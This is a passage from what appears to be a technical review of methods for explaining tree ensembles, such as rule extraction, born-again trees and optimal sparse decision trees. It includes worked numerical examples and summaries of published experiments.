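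The first estimate combines the rule's own counts with the ensemble's prediction for the region. RCProb adds up to five imaginary patients, but never more than the number of real patients the rule covers, and splits them between the classes in the proportions the ensemble predicts. If the rule covers five patients, all successes, and the ensemble gives a probability of success of 0.8, the estimate is (5 + 5 × 0.8) / (5 + 5) = 0.90.

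The second estimate looks at each condition separately, as a naive Bayes classifier does. Suppose the three conditions hold for 26, 30 and 20 of the 39 successes, and for 24, 20 and 16 of the 33 failures. RCProb adds 1 to each count, so that no probability is exactly 0 or 1:

- Success: 40/74 × 27/41 × 31/41 × 21/41 = 0.138
- Failure: 34/74 × 25/35 × 21/35 × 17/35 = 0.096

The estimated probability of success is 0.138 / (0.138 + 0.096), or 0.59.

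The weight of the second estimate is N/(N + 50), where N is the number of training rows the rule covers. Here N is 5, so the weight is 5/55, or 0.09, and the final probability is 0.09 × 0.59 + 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.87. In the real example, both methods found the rule "treated within 8.125 months and aged 50 or under", which covered 33 patients, all successes. RuleCOSI+ gave the rule a probability of 1.000 and RCProb gave it 0.956. The rule was right for six of seven held-out patients.

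For large rules, the mixture oddly gives most of the weight to the second estimate, from naive Bayes. Its weight is 95% when a rule covers 950 rows, even though the rule's own counts are precise at that size and naive Bayes wrongly treats the conditions as independent. Obregon found in a smaller test that giving more weight to the first estimate made log-loss worse, perhaps because the counts of selected rules are too optimistic. But the largest of the 23 benchmark datasets was one of only two where RCProb had a worse log-loss than RuleCOSI+ for forests (0.147 against 0.116).

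### Choosing the whole set at once

RuleCOSI+ and inTrees build their rule lists step by step, so an early choice can prevent a better combination later. Integer programming methods instead define the best set of rules with an objective and constraints on yes-or-no variables, and a solver searches for that set.

Bonasera and Carrizosa require each training row to meet exactly one of the selected rules. This is the constraint of Node Harvest with every weight equal to 0 or 1. Among the sets that satisfy it, the program balances the rules' total error against their total score for how many splits they share with other rules in the forest. The user caps the number of rules, using validation data to choose the cap. The leaves of any one tree in the forest already satisfy the constraint, so a solution exists whenever the cap is at least the number of leaves in the smallest tree. The result comes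 close to Hara and Hayashi's aim of one region per input. But a new case can meet several rules, and the method then uses the one that covers the most training rows, or a default if the case meets none.

Obregon mentions work by Takemura and Inoue (2021) that uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver finds solutions. Their conditions apply to the set of rules as a whole and to pairs of rules.

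Haddouchi and Berrado's Forest-ORE is an integer program that sets the number of rules through tolerances. It divides numerical features into categories, extracts the forest's rules and discards those that are weak, long or nearly identical to others. It then minimises the sum, over the selected rules, of

1 + (1 − confidence) + (1 − coverage) + 0.1 × (number of features) + 0.05 × (number of feature values).

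Confidence is the share of the rule's training rows that belong to the predicted class, coverage is the share of all rows that meet the conditions, and both counts are scaled to be at most 1. One rule that covers half the rows with a confidence of 0.8 costs about 1.7. Two perfect rules that cover a quarter each cost about 3.5. The objective alone would therefore choose the single rule, and only the constraints protect accuracy. In the experiments, these were:

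- The error on the covered training rows may exceed the forest's training error by at most one percentage point.
- The rules must cover at least 97.5% of the training rows.
- No row may meet more than three rules.
- At most half of the covered rows may meet more than one.

The program returns the set that minimizes its objective within these limits. A user can decide directly how much accuracy to give up. On 36 datasets, Forest-ORE selected 3.8 rules per class on average, with 3.3 features per rule, and covered 95% of the test cases. In the two-class problems, the forests had about 1,200 rules per class.

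Haddouchi and Berrado also measured fidelity separately for cases the forest got right and cases it got wrong, which few papers do. Forest-ORE agreed with the forest on 95% of the cases the forest got right, but on only 74% of those it got wrong. The figures for inTrees were 93% and 74%. Part of Forest-ORE's gap comes from cases that no rule covers, where its default agreed with the forest only about 55% of the time. On covered cases alone, its figures were 97% and 80%, so a smaller gap remains.

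A gap like this is expected because Forest-ORE evaluates its rules against the true labels. In one simulated example, a useless extra feature lowered the forest's accuracy to 90%, while Forest-ORE's four rules were always right. Haddouchi and Berrado think matching the forest's correct predictions matters more than matching its mistakes. But the rules can mislead an auditor looking for the forest's mistakes, because their predictions differ from the forest's on about a quarter of them.

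The cases where the rules and the forest disagree can still be useful, as a good place for a human reviewer to start looking for the forest's mistakes. Overall fidelity was 93%, which implies that the forests were right about 91% of the time. Of every 100 cases, the rules disagreed with the forest on about seven, and the forest was wrong in about two of those. The forest was therefore wrong in roughly a third of the disagreements, compared with 9% of all cases.

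## Can one tree stand in for the whole forest?

In a single tree, every case follows one path to one answer, so the rules never overlap and no case needs a default. A list of rules loses these properties, so several researchers have tried to replace the whole ensemble with one tree. Such a tree always exists. Skwerer and Zhang (2014), in *Computing affine combinations, distances and correlations of recursive partition functions*, point out that a weighted sum of trees is itself a tree, and they give an algorithm that builds it by cutting up the leaves of one tree with the splits of the next. However, the resulting tree can be too large to read.

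Leo Breiman and Nong Shang introduced the term "born-again tree" in 1996 for a single tree that approximates an ensemble. Vidal and colleagues later used it for a tree that matches the ensemble on every possible input, which requires a different algorithm.

### Growing a tree on the ensemble's outputs

Breiman and Shang generated new inputs, ran the ensemble on each one, and grew a single tree to predict the ensemble's outputs. According to Jiang (2022), *A Comparison of Single Tree Models*, they generated the inputs by picking a random row of the original data and, with probability 0.5, replacing a feature's value with the value from another random row.

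The tree learns how the ensemble behaves only where the generated inputs fall, so how they are generated determines where the tree is faithful. The single test x₁ > 0.5 imitates the three small voting trees from the start of the report everywhere except in the box where x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.5. Suppose the two features are always equal in the real population and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no real case falls in that box. If each feature has a 0.5 chance of being swapped for its value in another row, x₁ and x₂ come from different rows in 75% of the generated inputs. A tenth of those, or 7.5% of all generated inputs, land in the box. A tree grown on these inputs may therefore add splits for cases that never occur.

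Swapping changes most rows when there are many features. With ten, a generated row has about a one in a thousand chance of keeping all its original values. Adding a little random noise to each real row instead stays close to the data, but it puts few inputs in the box, so the resulting tree may be wrong there.

Trees grown this way tend to become deep because they don't run out of data as early as an ordinary tree does. With at least ten rows per leaf, a tree grown on 1,000 rows can have at most 100 leaves, but one grown on a million generated rows can have 100,000. The labels also contain no noise, since the ensemble always gives the same output for the same input. Testing on held-out generated data will therefore keep favouring extra splits as long as they follow the ensemble more closely, so the user has to decide when to stop.

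Jiang tried the procedure on BART, the Bayesian sum of small trees, using six regression datasets of 167 to 1,030 rows and generating ten new rows for each original one. The born-again tree had a significantly smaller error than an ordinary tree on all six datasets at a maximum depth of 3, and on five of them at depths 4 and 5. It usually had more leaves, which may explain part of the gain. BART was far more accurate than the born-again tree, especially on the larger datasets.

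### How many samples make a split reliable?

A tree grown on random inputs may change if the inputs are drawn again. The standard algorithm picks each split by its immediate benefit, so if two candidates are almost equally good, the choice between them depends on which inputs were drawn, and everything below that split changes too. In *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, Zhou and Hooker (2016) reduce this problem by generating more inputs until the choice of split is reliable. They call the result an approximation tree.

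Their method scores a split with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, averaged over the two sides of the split and weighted by their sizes. Lower is better. A side with an even mix of two classes scores 0.5, and a side with an 80–20 mix scores 0.32. Let Δ be the observed difference in score between the best split and a rival, based on n generated inputs. In a large sample, Δ is approximately normal with variance σ²/n, where σ² can be estimated from the same inputs. If we drew a second sample of the same size, its difference would vary around Δ with variance 2σ²/n, since both samples contain random error. The second sample would favour the same split with probability at least 1 − α if

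|Δ| > z_α × √(2σ²/n),

where z_α is the matching point of the normal curve, about 1.28 for α = 0.1.

When a comparison fails this test, its p-value (the estimated chance that the rival would win next time) shows how many inputs would be enough:

n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)².

Suppose 1,000 inputs give a p-value of 0.4. Then z_p is 0.25, and the method needs about 25,600 inputs. If the rival were half as far behind, the method would need four times as many. The method adds up the p-values of all the rivals, which gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them would win. Ten rivals with p-values of 0.02 each add up to 0.2, which is too high for α = 0.1. To keep the list of rivals short, Zhou and Hooker consider only thresholds that the original training data would allow, and discard clearly worse rivals along the way. They also cap the number of inputs per split and accept the current best split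 when they reach the cap.

The method generates inputs by adding random noise to real rows and occasionally switching a categorical feature to a neighbouring category. Further down the tree, it uses only the original rows that reach the current node.

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) trained a forest of 100 trees on 1,000 simulated points with five features, then approximated it with a five-layer tree. The tree agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs, whether the cap on inputs used to build it was 10,000 or a million. But all 100 repetitions produced the same tree only with the higher cap. Many different trees can therefore imitate a forest about equally well, so a tree's high fidelity doesn't show that its splits are special.

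Zhou and Hooker's main application was a questionnaire for severe depression with 88 questions and 836 patients. Their tree asks a patient at most four questions and agrees with the forest on about 90% of cases. Giving every patient the same answer would probably agree much less often, since about 69% of the patients didn't have severe depression. With up to a million generated patients per split, 92 of 100 trees had the same top four levels. One level further down, the most common structure appeared in only 68 trees.

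In a small test in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022), depth-3 approximation trees did not settle on a stable structure over 100 repetitions on a breast cancer dataset. The paper suggests this happens because each split depends on all the splits above it, and testing splits one at a time doesn't control the error of the whole tree.

The 2018 paper adds a rule for when to stop growing the tree. A random forest's predictions have a known approximate variance, so one can test whether they differ within a node by more than chance. If they don't, further splits would only copy noise in the forest. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 simulated datasets in which the outcome depended on a single threshold. All but three of the trees split once, and none split again. On the real datasets, the trees reached their maximum depth before meeting the test's stopping condition,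 which suggests that a shallow tree leaves out real patterns that the forest has found.

It also helps to concentrate the generated inputs where they are needed. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, actively sample new inputs as the tree grows, and test this on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics* proves that with enough samples the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree, the tree the standard algorithm would grow with unlimited samples from the ensemble.

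### The smallest tree that never disagrees

Vidal and colleagues developed a method that doesn't use sampling. It takes an ensemble that votes and finds the smallest tree that gives the same class for every possible input, where size means depth, number of leaves, or depth with ties broken by number of leaves. The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells, and the vote is constant inside each cell. The tree therefore only has to separate cells with different votes, and it can do so using only the ensemble's thresholds.

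The algorithm is a dynamic program, which solves small problems, stores the answers and combines them. Each small problem is a box of neighbouring cells, and the answer is D, the depth of the shallowest tree that reproduces the votes inside the box:

- D(box) = 0 if all its cells have the same vote.
- Otherwise, D(box) is the minimum of 1 + max(D(one side), D(other side)) over all ways of cutting the box in two at a threshold.

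The three small voting trees give a grid of six cells:

| | x₁ up to 0.3 | x₁ from 0.3 to 0.5 | x₁ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The grid contains 6 × 3 = 18 boxes, because the three columns have six runs of neighbours and the two rows have three. Six of the boxes are single cells with D = 0. Each full row has D = 1, since one cut separates its zeros from its ones. The four cells to the right of 0.3 contain a single 0, which takes two cuts to isolate, so that box has D = 2. The four cells to the left of 0.5 contain a single 1 and also have D = 2. Three cuts are possible for the whole grid:

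| First cut | D of the two sides | Depth of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at 0.3 | 0 and 2 | 3 |
| x₁ at 0.5 | 2 and 0 | 3 |
| x₂ at 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The shallowest tree therefore tests x₂ > 0.5 first. If that is true, it tests x₁ > 0.3 next; otherwise, it tests x₁ > 0.5. The tree has four leaves and reproduces the vote exactly.

Trying every cut of every box is too slow for larger grids, so Vidal and colleagues reduce the search in several ways:

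- They don't check every cell to find out whether a box has a single vote. If both sides of a cut have D = 0, comparing one cell from each side is enough.
- A box never needs a deeper tree than a larger box around it, because the larger box's tree also works inside. In the example, cutting x₁ at 0.5 leaves a side with D = 2, so the whole grid needs a depth of at least 2. The cut on x₂ achieves this, and the search can stop.
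- If the left side of a cut already needs at least as deep a tree as the right side, moving the cut to the right can't help, because it only enlarges the left side. The search can therefore home in on the best threshold by repeated halving, which takes about 7 tries instead of 100 for a feature with 100 thresholds.

The last shortcut works only for minimising depth, so finding the tree with the fewest leaves takes longer.

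### What Vidal and colleagues proved

The algorithm returns a tree of provably minimal size, but its running time can grow exponentially. Vidal and colleagues show that a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist, by converting 3-SAT, a classic hard puzzle, into a born-again tree problem. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether k conditions can all hold at once, where each condition requires at least one of three yes-or-no variables to have a stated value.

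Each condition becomes a tree of depth 3 that votes yes if the condition holds. Another k − 1 trees always vote no, so yes wins only if all k conditions hold. If they can't all hold at once, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf with the answer no. A fast way to find the smallest tree could therefore quickly settle whether all the conditions can hold together, which makes finding the smallest tree NP-hard. This is true whether size means depth, number of leaves, or both, with either one taking priority.

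They also prove that the shallowest faithful tree is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees. Hanging a copy of the second tree from every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third from every leaf of the result, and so on, gives a faithful tree of that depth. Some ensembles need the full depth. Suppose d trees each test a different feature, and enough constant trees vote for class 1 that class 0 wins only if all d trees vote for it. Any faithful tree then has a path with all d tests.

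### Tree sizes, running times and pruning

The experiments used forests of 10 trees, each with a depth of at most 3, trained on six datasets with 210 to 17,898 rows and 7 to 17 features. Vidal and colleagues first grouped the values of each continuous feature into ten bins, which left at most nine thresholds per feature. They chose datasets on which a ten-tree forest was clearly better than a single ordinary tree. The table gives averages over ten training sets for each dataset.

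| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Smallest possible depth | Leaves of the shallowest tree | The same tree after pruning | Fewest possible leaves | The same tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 12.5 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 890.1 | 23.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 8.9 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 11.4 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 8.6 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 39.2 | 12.0 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
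| Diabetes | 53.7 | 9.6 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 169.7 | 30.7 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 10.2 | 450.9 | 21.5 | 214.6 | 14.2 |
| Average | 51.2 | 9.3 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 227.1 | 16.3 |

An exact tree is easy to follow for one case but hard to read as a whole. With an average depth of 9.3, it needs at most nine or ten tests per case, compared with up to 30 in the forest. But the shallowest tree had 11 times as many leaves as the forest's ten trees combined. Even the tree with the fewest leaves had more than four times as many, because of the breast cancer, diabetes and seeds datasets. Minimising leaves can also make the tree deeper. For diabetes, the depth rose from 9.6 to 15.0.

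Minimising depth took 0.01 to 0.91 seconds on five datasets and 39 seconds on breast cancer. Minimising leaves took up to 18 seconds on those five and 23 minutes on breast cancer. In further tests on the credit data, the time grew exponentially with the number of features and much more slowly with the number of trees. More training rows made the algorithm faster, because the trees then tend to use the same thresholds, which leaves a smaller grid.

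The pruning step removes the parts of the tree that no training row reaches. Working from the bottom up, it checks each split, and if all the training rows fall on one side, it deletes the split and keeps that side. This reduced the shallowest trees from 567 leaves to 33 on average. Over 90% of their leaves had therefore described inputs that the training data didn't contain, such as pregnant men.

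Average accuracy on new data fell only from 0.804 to 0.803, with the largest drop on the breast cancer dataset, from 0.953 to 0.946. Vidal and colleagues don't directly compare the pruned tree's predictions with the forest's. Pruning never sends a training row to a different leaf, so the pruned tree still matches the forest on every training row, but it is no longer guaranteed to match on other inputs.

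### Larger forests and averaged outputs

Vidal and colleagues also propose a faster method that keeps the guarantee but gives up minimal size. It samples 1,000 random cells from a box and picks the cut that best separates their votes, instead of trying every cut. If the sampled cells all have the same vote, an integer programming solver checks the rest, and the method keeps cutting if the solver finds an exception. On the six datasets, the method took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees were 23% deeper or had 20% more leaves than the best possible. It also finished in less than a minute on MiniBooNE, which has 50 features and over 130,000 rows.

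Speed doesn't solve the problem of size, which is much worse for forests that average numbers than for forests that vote. A vote has only a few possible results, so many cells can share a leaf, but crossing any threshold can change an average. For the ensemble of 160 one-split trees on 8 features described at the start of the report, if every split changes its tree's output, each of the 38 billion grid cells needs its own leaf. The tree would be only about 40 tests deep, but too large to store comfortably or to read. Skwerer and Zhang's merging algorithm gives an exact tree for such sums, but can't avoid this growth.

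One response is to allow more complicated tests. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) proposes rebuilding the ensemble as an optimal tree with multivariate splits, which test a combination of features. One such split can produce a slanted boundary that single-feature splits can only approximate in steps, so the tree can be smaller. But a condition such as 0.4 × age + 0.7 × income > 50 is harder to interpret than a threshold on one feature, so leaf count overstates how readable such a tree is.

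### Merging the rules before growing the tree

*Explainable decision forest* (Sagi and Rokach, 2020) introduced forest-based trees, a method that builds a single tree from the forest's rules instead of from generated inputs. The method first combines rules from different trees into conjunctions, which join the rules' conditions with "and". It then arranges the conjunctions into a hierarchy, which becomes the new tree.

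In the three-tree example, the conjunctions would be the six regions of the ensemble. A split on x₂ > 0.5 divides them into two groups of three, and a split on x₁ then separates the outputs within each group, giving the same four-leaf tree as before. Ten trees of eight leaves each can produce up to 8^10, or about a billion, conjunctions. For a forest of ordinary size, the method can keep only some of them, so the result is an approximation.

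Sagi and Rokach describe their aim as preserving the forest's predictive performance, so the single tree should match the forest's accuracy but need not agree with it on every input. Their first version worked only for forests whose trees are trained independently. In *Approximating XGBoost with an interpretable decision tree*, they extended it to boosted trees, where merging is more useful because a single boosted tree means little without the others. *Improved version of explainable decision forest* focuses on computing time and reports that, on 30 public datasets, the method approximated the forest's predictions in less time.

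### Picking the most typical tree

A simpler approach is to choose one of the forest's own trees. Banerjee, Ding and Noone (2012), in *Identifying representative trees from ensembles*, measure the distance between every two trees and pick the tree with the smallest average distance to all the others. They propose several distances:

- The share of features that one tree uses and the other doesn't. If one tree uses features 1, 5, 6 and 8 and another uses 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9, there are five mismatches, so with ten features the distance is 0.5.
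- The share of pairs of patients that one tree puts in the same leaf and the other separates.
- The average squared difference between the two trees' predictions.

They also use a combined measure, the product of the first two. Each distance can pick a different tree. Banerjee and colleagues grew 500 trees on 1,507 kidney cancer patients to predict who would have only part of the kidney removed. Two of the most typical trees by the first distance used the same four features (tumour size, age, history of hypertension and other illnesses), but one had eight leaves and the other five.

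The most typical tree is a real part of the forest, but it can be a poor substitute for the whole. A forest predicts well because averaging its trees cancels their individual errors, and that benefit is lost when only one tree is kept. Random forests also choose each split from a random subset of the features, so even the typical tree's first split may use a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

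To avoid this, some researchers build an artificial representative tree, which combines splits from the forest into a new tree that is as close as possible to the forest's trees. They can restrict the new tree to features that appear important. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, measure closeness by how much each tree uses each feature. A split at the root counts 1, a split on the next level 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, and the total for each feature is divided by the depth of the tree. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between these scores.

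This distance ignores thresholds and outputs. Suppose one tree splits on x₁ at the root and on x₂ at both nodes below it, and another splits on x₂ at the root and on x₁ at both nodes below. Both features score 1/2 in both trees, so the distance is zero, even if the trees predict opposite outcomes. An artificial tree can therefore have a small distance to the forest without making similar predictions, so its fidelity has to be measured separately.

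### Groups of one to ten trees

Kronziel and colleagues tested whether a few representative trees do better than one. They averaged the predictions of groups of k trees, with k from 1 to 10. To make the trees in a group differ from each other, they divided the forest's 500 trees into k clusters of similar trees and took one representative from each, either the most typical tree or an artificial one. They compared these groups with the k most typical trees overall and with k trees picked at random.

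The study used two simulations with 100 features and 100 repetitions each. In one, the outcome is the sum of four features plus noise, and in the other it depends nonlinearly on eight features. Kronziel and colleagues also started with 33 public regression datasets and kept 19, mainly those on which the forest explained more than 30% of the variation. In the public datasets, each leaf of an artificial tree had to contain at least about a tenth of the training rows, so a tree could have at most about ten leaves.

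Larger groups were generally closer to the forest, more accurate and more consistent when the training data changed. In the simulations, groups of artificial trees followed the forest more closely than groups of typical trees, particularly when the groups were small, and the artificial trees rarely used features that had no effect. On most public datasets, larger groups of typical trees were closer to the forest and more accurate than larger groups of artificial trees, although the artificial trees had fewer leaves. Random trees often caught up with typical ones as the groups grew, so much of the improvement probably comes from averaging more trees rather than choosing them carefully.

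Clustering by similarity did help the artificial trees, often bringing them closer to the forest than random clusters did, but it improved accuracy less consistently. Building these trees took about 12 minutes in a typical run, compared with less than a second for picking typical trees, and on five datasets at least one run exceeded the 15-hour limit.

To weigh accuracy against size, Kronziel and colleagues use a score similar to BIC, in which lower is better:

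n ln(MSE) + 4 (M + 1) ln n,

where n is the number of test rows, MSE the mean squared error on them and M the total number of leaves in the group. With 1,000 test rows, each leaf costs 27.6 points, so an extra tree with eight leaves costs 221. It has to reduce the error by about 20% to pay for itself. The score generally got worse as groups grew, in both simulations and on most public datasets, so by this measure one small tree is usually better than several.

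That result depends heavily on the form of the score. BIC's penalty corrects for the advantage a complex model has on the data used to fit it, but here the error comes from separate test data and needs no such correction. The penalty instead counts against a tree for each leaf someone has to read, and its weight depends on the number of test rows. With 100,000 rows, the same eight-leaf tree would only need to reduce the error by about 0.4%. The score also measures error against the true outcomes, so it doesn't show how well a group explains the forest. Kronziel and colleagues say that a low score doesn't establish sufficient fidelity, and recommend looking at the separate measures too.

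A group of trees also brings back some of the difficulty of reading a forest. Five trees with eight leaves each have only 40 leaves in total but up to 8^5 = 32,768 combinations of leaves. For each case, the reader has to follow five paths and average the results. Kronziel and colleagues didn't test whether people understand such groups, so it is unknown how many trees a group can have before the benefit ends.

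### What each kind of tree guarantees

An exact tree can be used to check claims about all inputs. If a bank wants to know whether its forest ever refuses an applicant with an income above $100,000 and no missed payments, it can look at every leaf of the exact tree that such an applicant could reach. If all of those leaves approve the loan, the forest approves every such applicant. An approximate tree cannot settle this question, even with 99.9% fidelity, because the exceptions may be among the remaining 0.1%.

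Even if a tree only approximates the ensemble, the user can bound how often the two disagree on typical inputs. The ensemble needs very little computation to label an input, so the user can test the finished tree on as many fresh inputs as needed. If the tree agrees with the ensemble on all of 300,000, the true rate of disagreement is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for inputs generated in the same way as the test inputs. If they were made by adding noise to real rows, it applies to cases like those in the data. Swapping feature values between rows is less useful because it produces many cases that can't occur.

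The stability and convergence results don't guarantee that the tree is the best of its size. Zhou and Hooker's test ensures only that another random sample would probably lead to the same split, and the convergence proof ensures only that the tree approaches the greedy one. In the checkerboard pattern that Hara and Hayashi used, four leaves are enough, but no first split improves the Gini index. A perfectly symmetric ensemble would leave the candidate splits tied however many inputs the test used. A real forest has small irregularities that break the tie, so with enough samples the method would choose the same first split every time, but for reasons unrelated to the pattern. The exact method doesn't have this weakness, because it compares complete trees instead of single splits.

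None of these guarantees covers retraining the forest on new data. Zhou and colleagues control the randomness of the generated inputs but leave variation from retraining for future work. This variation probably affects exact trees the most, since they have to reproduce every accidental feature of the forest, including its votes in regions with no training data.

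## Should one simplify a forest or fit a small model from the start?

All the methods described so far start with a trained ensemble. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit should instead fit a readable model directly to the data.

### Rudin's argument

The argument has four premises:

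1. A simplified model that matched the ensemble everywhere would make the ensemble unnecessary. If people still need the ensemble, the simplified model must be wrong for some inputs.
2. Readers can't tell which inputs those are. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and any given explanation could be one of them.
3. Even where the predictions agree, the simplified model may use different features.
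4. A readable model is often just as accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, so there is rarely a reason to put up with these problems.

Vidal and colleagues built trees guaranteed to match the forest exactly, but pruning them to a readable size removed that guarantee. The trees are therefore not a clear counterexample to the claim that a simplification must be wrong somewhere.

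The claim that readers can't tell where the rules fail holds for a judge or doctor who has only the printed rules. Readers who also have the ensemble can run both models on a case and see whether the answers match.

Rudin illustrates the point about features with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and if the effect of age is curved, a linear model can't capture it fully and can attribute the rest to race.

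The evidence for equal accuracy is mixed. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicts rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS with more than 130 inputs. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match a good forest. A better example is a 2018 credit-scoring competition, in which readable models performed as well as the black boxes the organisers asked for.

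Long lists of inputs also lead to more data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. Printing a few simplified rules next to the original model doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the model still needs all its inputs.

Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computing time and more expert work. She considers the effort worthwhile when mistakes are expensive.

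### What an ensemble can still contribute

The argument doesn't help an auditor who has to examine an ensemble already in use, because a new tree fitted to the outcomes is a different model.

An ensemble's predictions can also be better training material than the raw labels. Suppose 60% of the cases in some region belong to class 1, and the data contain ten cases from that region. Most of their labels will be class 0 about 17% of the time, and the labels will split evenly another 20% of the time. An ensemble also uses cases from neighbouring regions, so a tree fitted to its predictions is less likely to reproduce these chance errors. The tree will copy the ensemble's mistakes, though, and in Afrabandpey and colleagues' experiments the advantage wasn't significant for the smallest trees.

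The ensemble's thresholds can also narrow the search for a good small model, which matters because that search is very large.

### Searching for the best small tree

The standard tree algorithm is greedy and never reconsiders a split. An optimal sparse tree instead minimises, over all trees up to some depth,

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Unlike the score in DefragTrees, this objective has no term for the inputs, so another rule is worth adding only if it improves prediction of the labels.

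The difficulty is the number of candidate trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4 for only 20 features. The fastest exact algorithms, such as GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), use branch and bound to avoid trying them all. For each group of cases that a split could create, they track the lowest objective value that might be possible and the lowest found so far.

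Suppose any subtrees for the two sides of one split must have losses of at least 0.08 and 0.07, and the algorithm has already found subtrees with losses of 0.05 and 0.06 for the two sides of another split. The first split has a total loss of at least 0.15 and the second at most 0.11, so the algorithm drops the first without finding its best tree.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite earlier studies that found optimal trees 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points on some datasets. Babbar and colleagues found that near-optimal trees tend to make greedy splits close to the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly only near the root, fills in the rest greedily, and then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds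 and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar results.

Researchers disagree about whether searching thoroughly for the best tree leads to overfitting. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, states that optimal trees often overfit and are feasible only up to depth 4. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) tested whether optimal trees are more prone to overfitting and concluded that they are not. It found them smaller and more accurate on average than greedy ones, if the user tunes their settings. The depth limit also matters less now that Babbar and colleagues have computed near-optimal trees of depth 5 and 6.

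### Using an ensemble to guide the search

McTavish, Zhong and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021). They train a small boosted ensemble and use it to make three guesses that speed up the search for an optimal tree.

The most useful guess is which thresholds to consider. A dataset on reoffending in the Netherlands has only nine features, but allowing a split between every two neighbouring values gives 53,890 possible splits. McTavish and colleagues keep only the thresholds that the boosted ensemble uses. They then remove the least important threshold, refit the ensemble and repeat until its training performance drops.

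They also guess how deep the tree needs to be. Their theorem shows that a depth of 15 is enough to match the complexity of 100 trees of depth 3. This is conservative, and in the experiments they used limits between 2 and 5.

The last guess is the lowest penalized error that any subtree could reach on a group of cases. It is set to the ensemble's error on that group plus the penalty for one leaf. If the ensemble misclassifies 30 cases in the group, out of 1,000 training cases in total, and λ is 0.001, the guess is 0.031. The search stops on that group once it finds a subtree whose penalized error is no higher than the guess. This shortcut can miss a better tree, but the penalized error of the tree it finds exceeds the best tree's by at most the share of training cases that the ensemble gets wrong and the best tree gets right.

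Together the guesses typically made the search 10 to 100 times faster. Without guessed thresholds, the exact algorithms ran out of time (30 minutes) or memory (125 GB) on all seven datasets. With all the guesses, finding a seven-leaf tree for the COMPAS data took half a second and finding a nine-leaf tree took 35 seconds. The trees classified 68.9% and 69.6% of test cases correctly, respectively. Some of the trees were more accurate on test data than an ensemble of 100 boosted trees.

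McTavish and colleagues also bound how much accuracy the tree can lose. Its training error exceeds the ensemble's by at most λ times the number of extra leaves in a tree that matches the reduced ensemble on every training case, compared with the optimal tree. If the matching tree has 33 leaves, the average for Vidal and colleagues' pruned trees, and the optimal tree has 10, the bound is 2.3 percentage points at λ = 0.001. With a matching tree of 500 leaves, the bound would be 49 points, which is too loose to be useful.

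Like DefragTrees in its documented form, this method takes thresholds from the ensemble and fits the true labels. The resulting tree replaces the ensemble and may not describe it faithfully. The tree's quality also depends on the ensemble, and McTavish and colleagues lost accuracy when they deliberately used a poor one. Babbar and colleagues use the same guessed thresholds, so even their recent method for fitting a small tree directly begins by training an ensemble.

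### Adding up small trees or rules

A single tree represents additive effects inefficiently. Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, give the example of an output that rises by 1 if x₁ > 0, and by another 1 if x₂ and x₃ are both above 0. Two trees added together need 1 + 2 = 3 splits, but one tree needs at least 5 because it has to repeat the tests of x₂ and x₃ under both branches of the split on x₁.

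The FIGS algorithm grows several trees at the same time. At each step, it computes the errors that remain after adding up the current trees' predictions. It then finds the best way to split each leaf of every tree or start a new tree, and makes the split that reduces the remaining error most. It stops when it reaches a limit on the total number of splits.

Across six classification and nine regression datasets, FIGS was on average the most accurate of the readable methods when models had very few splits. With fewer than 15 splits, it beat a forest of 100 trees on data about credit and reoffending. On the smallest classification dataset, it began to overfit after about ten splits.

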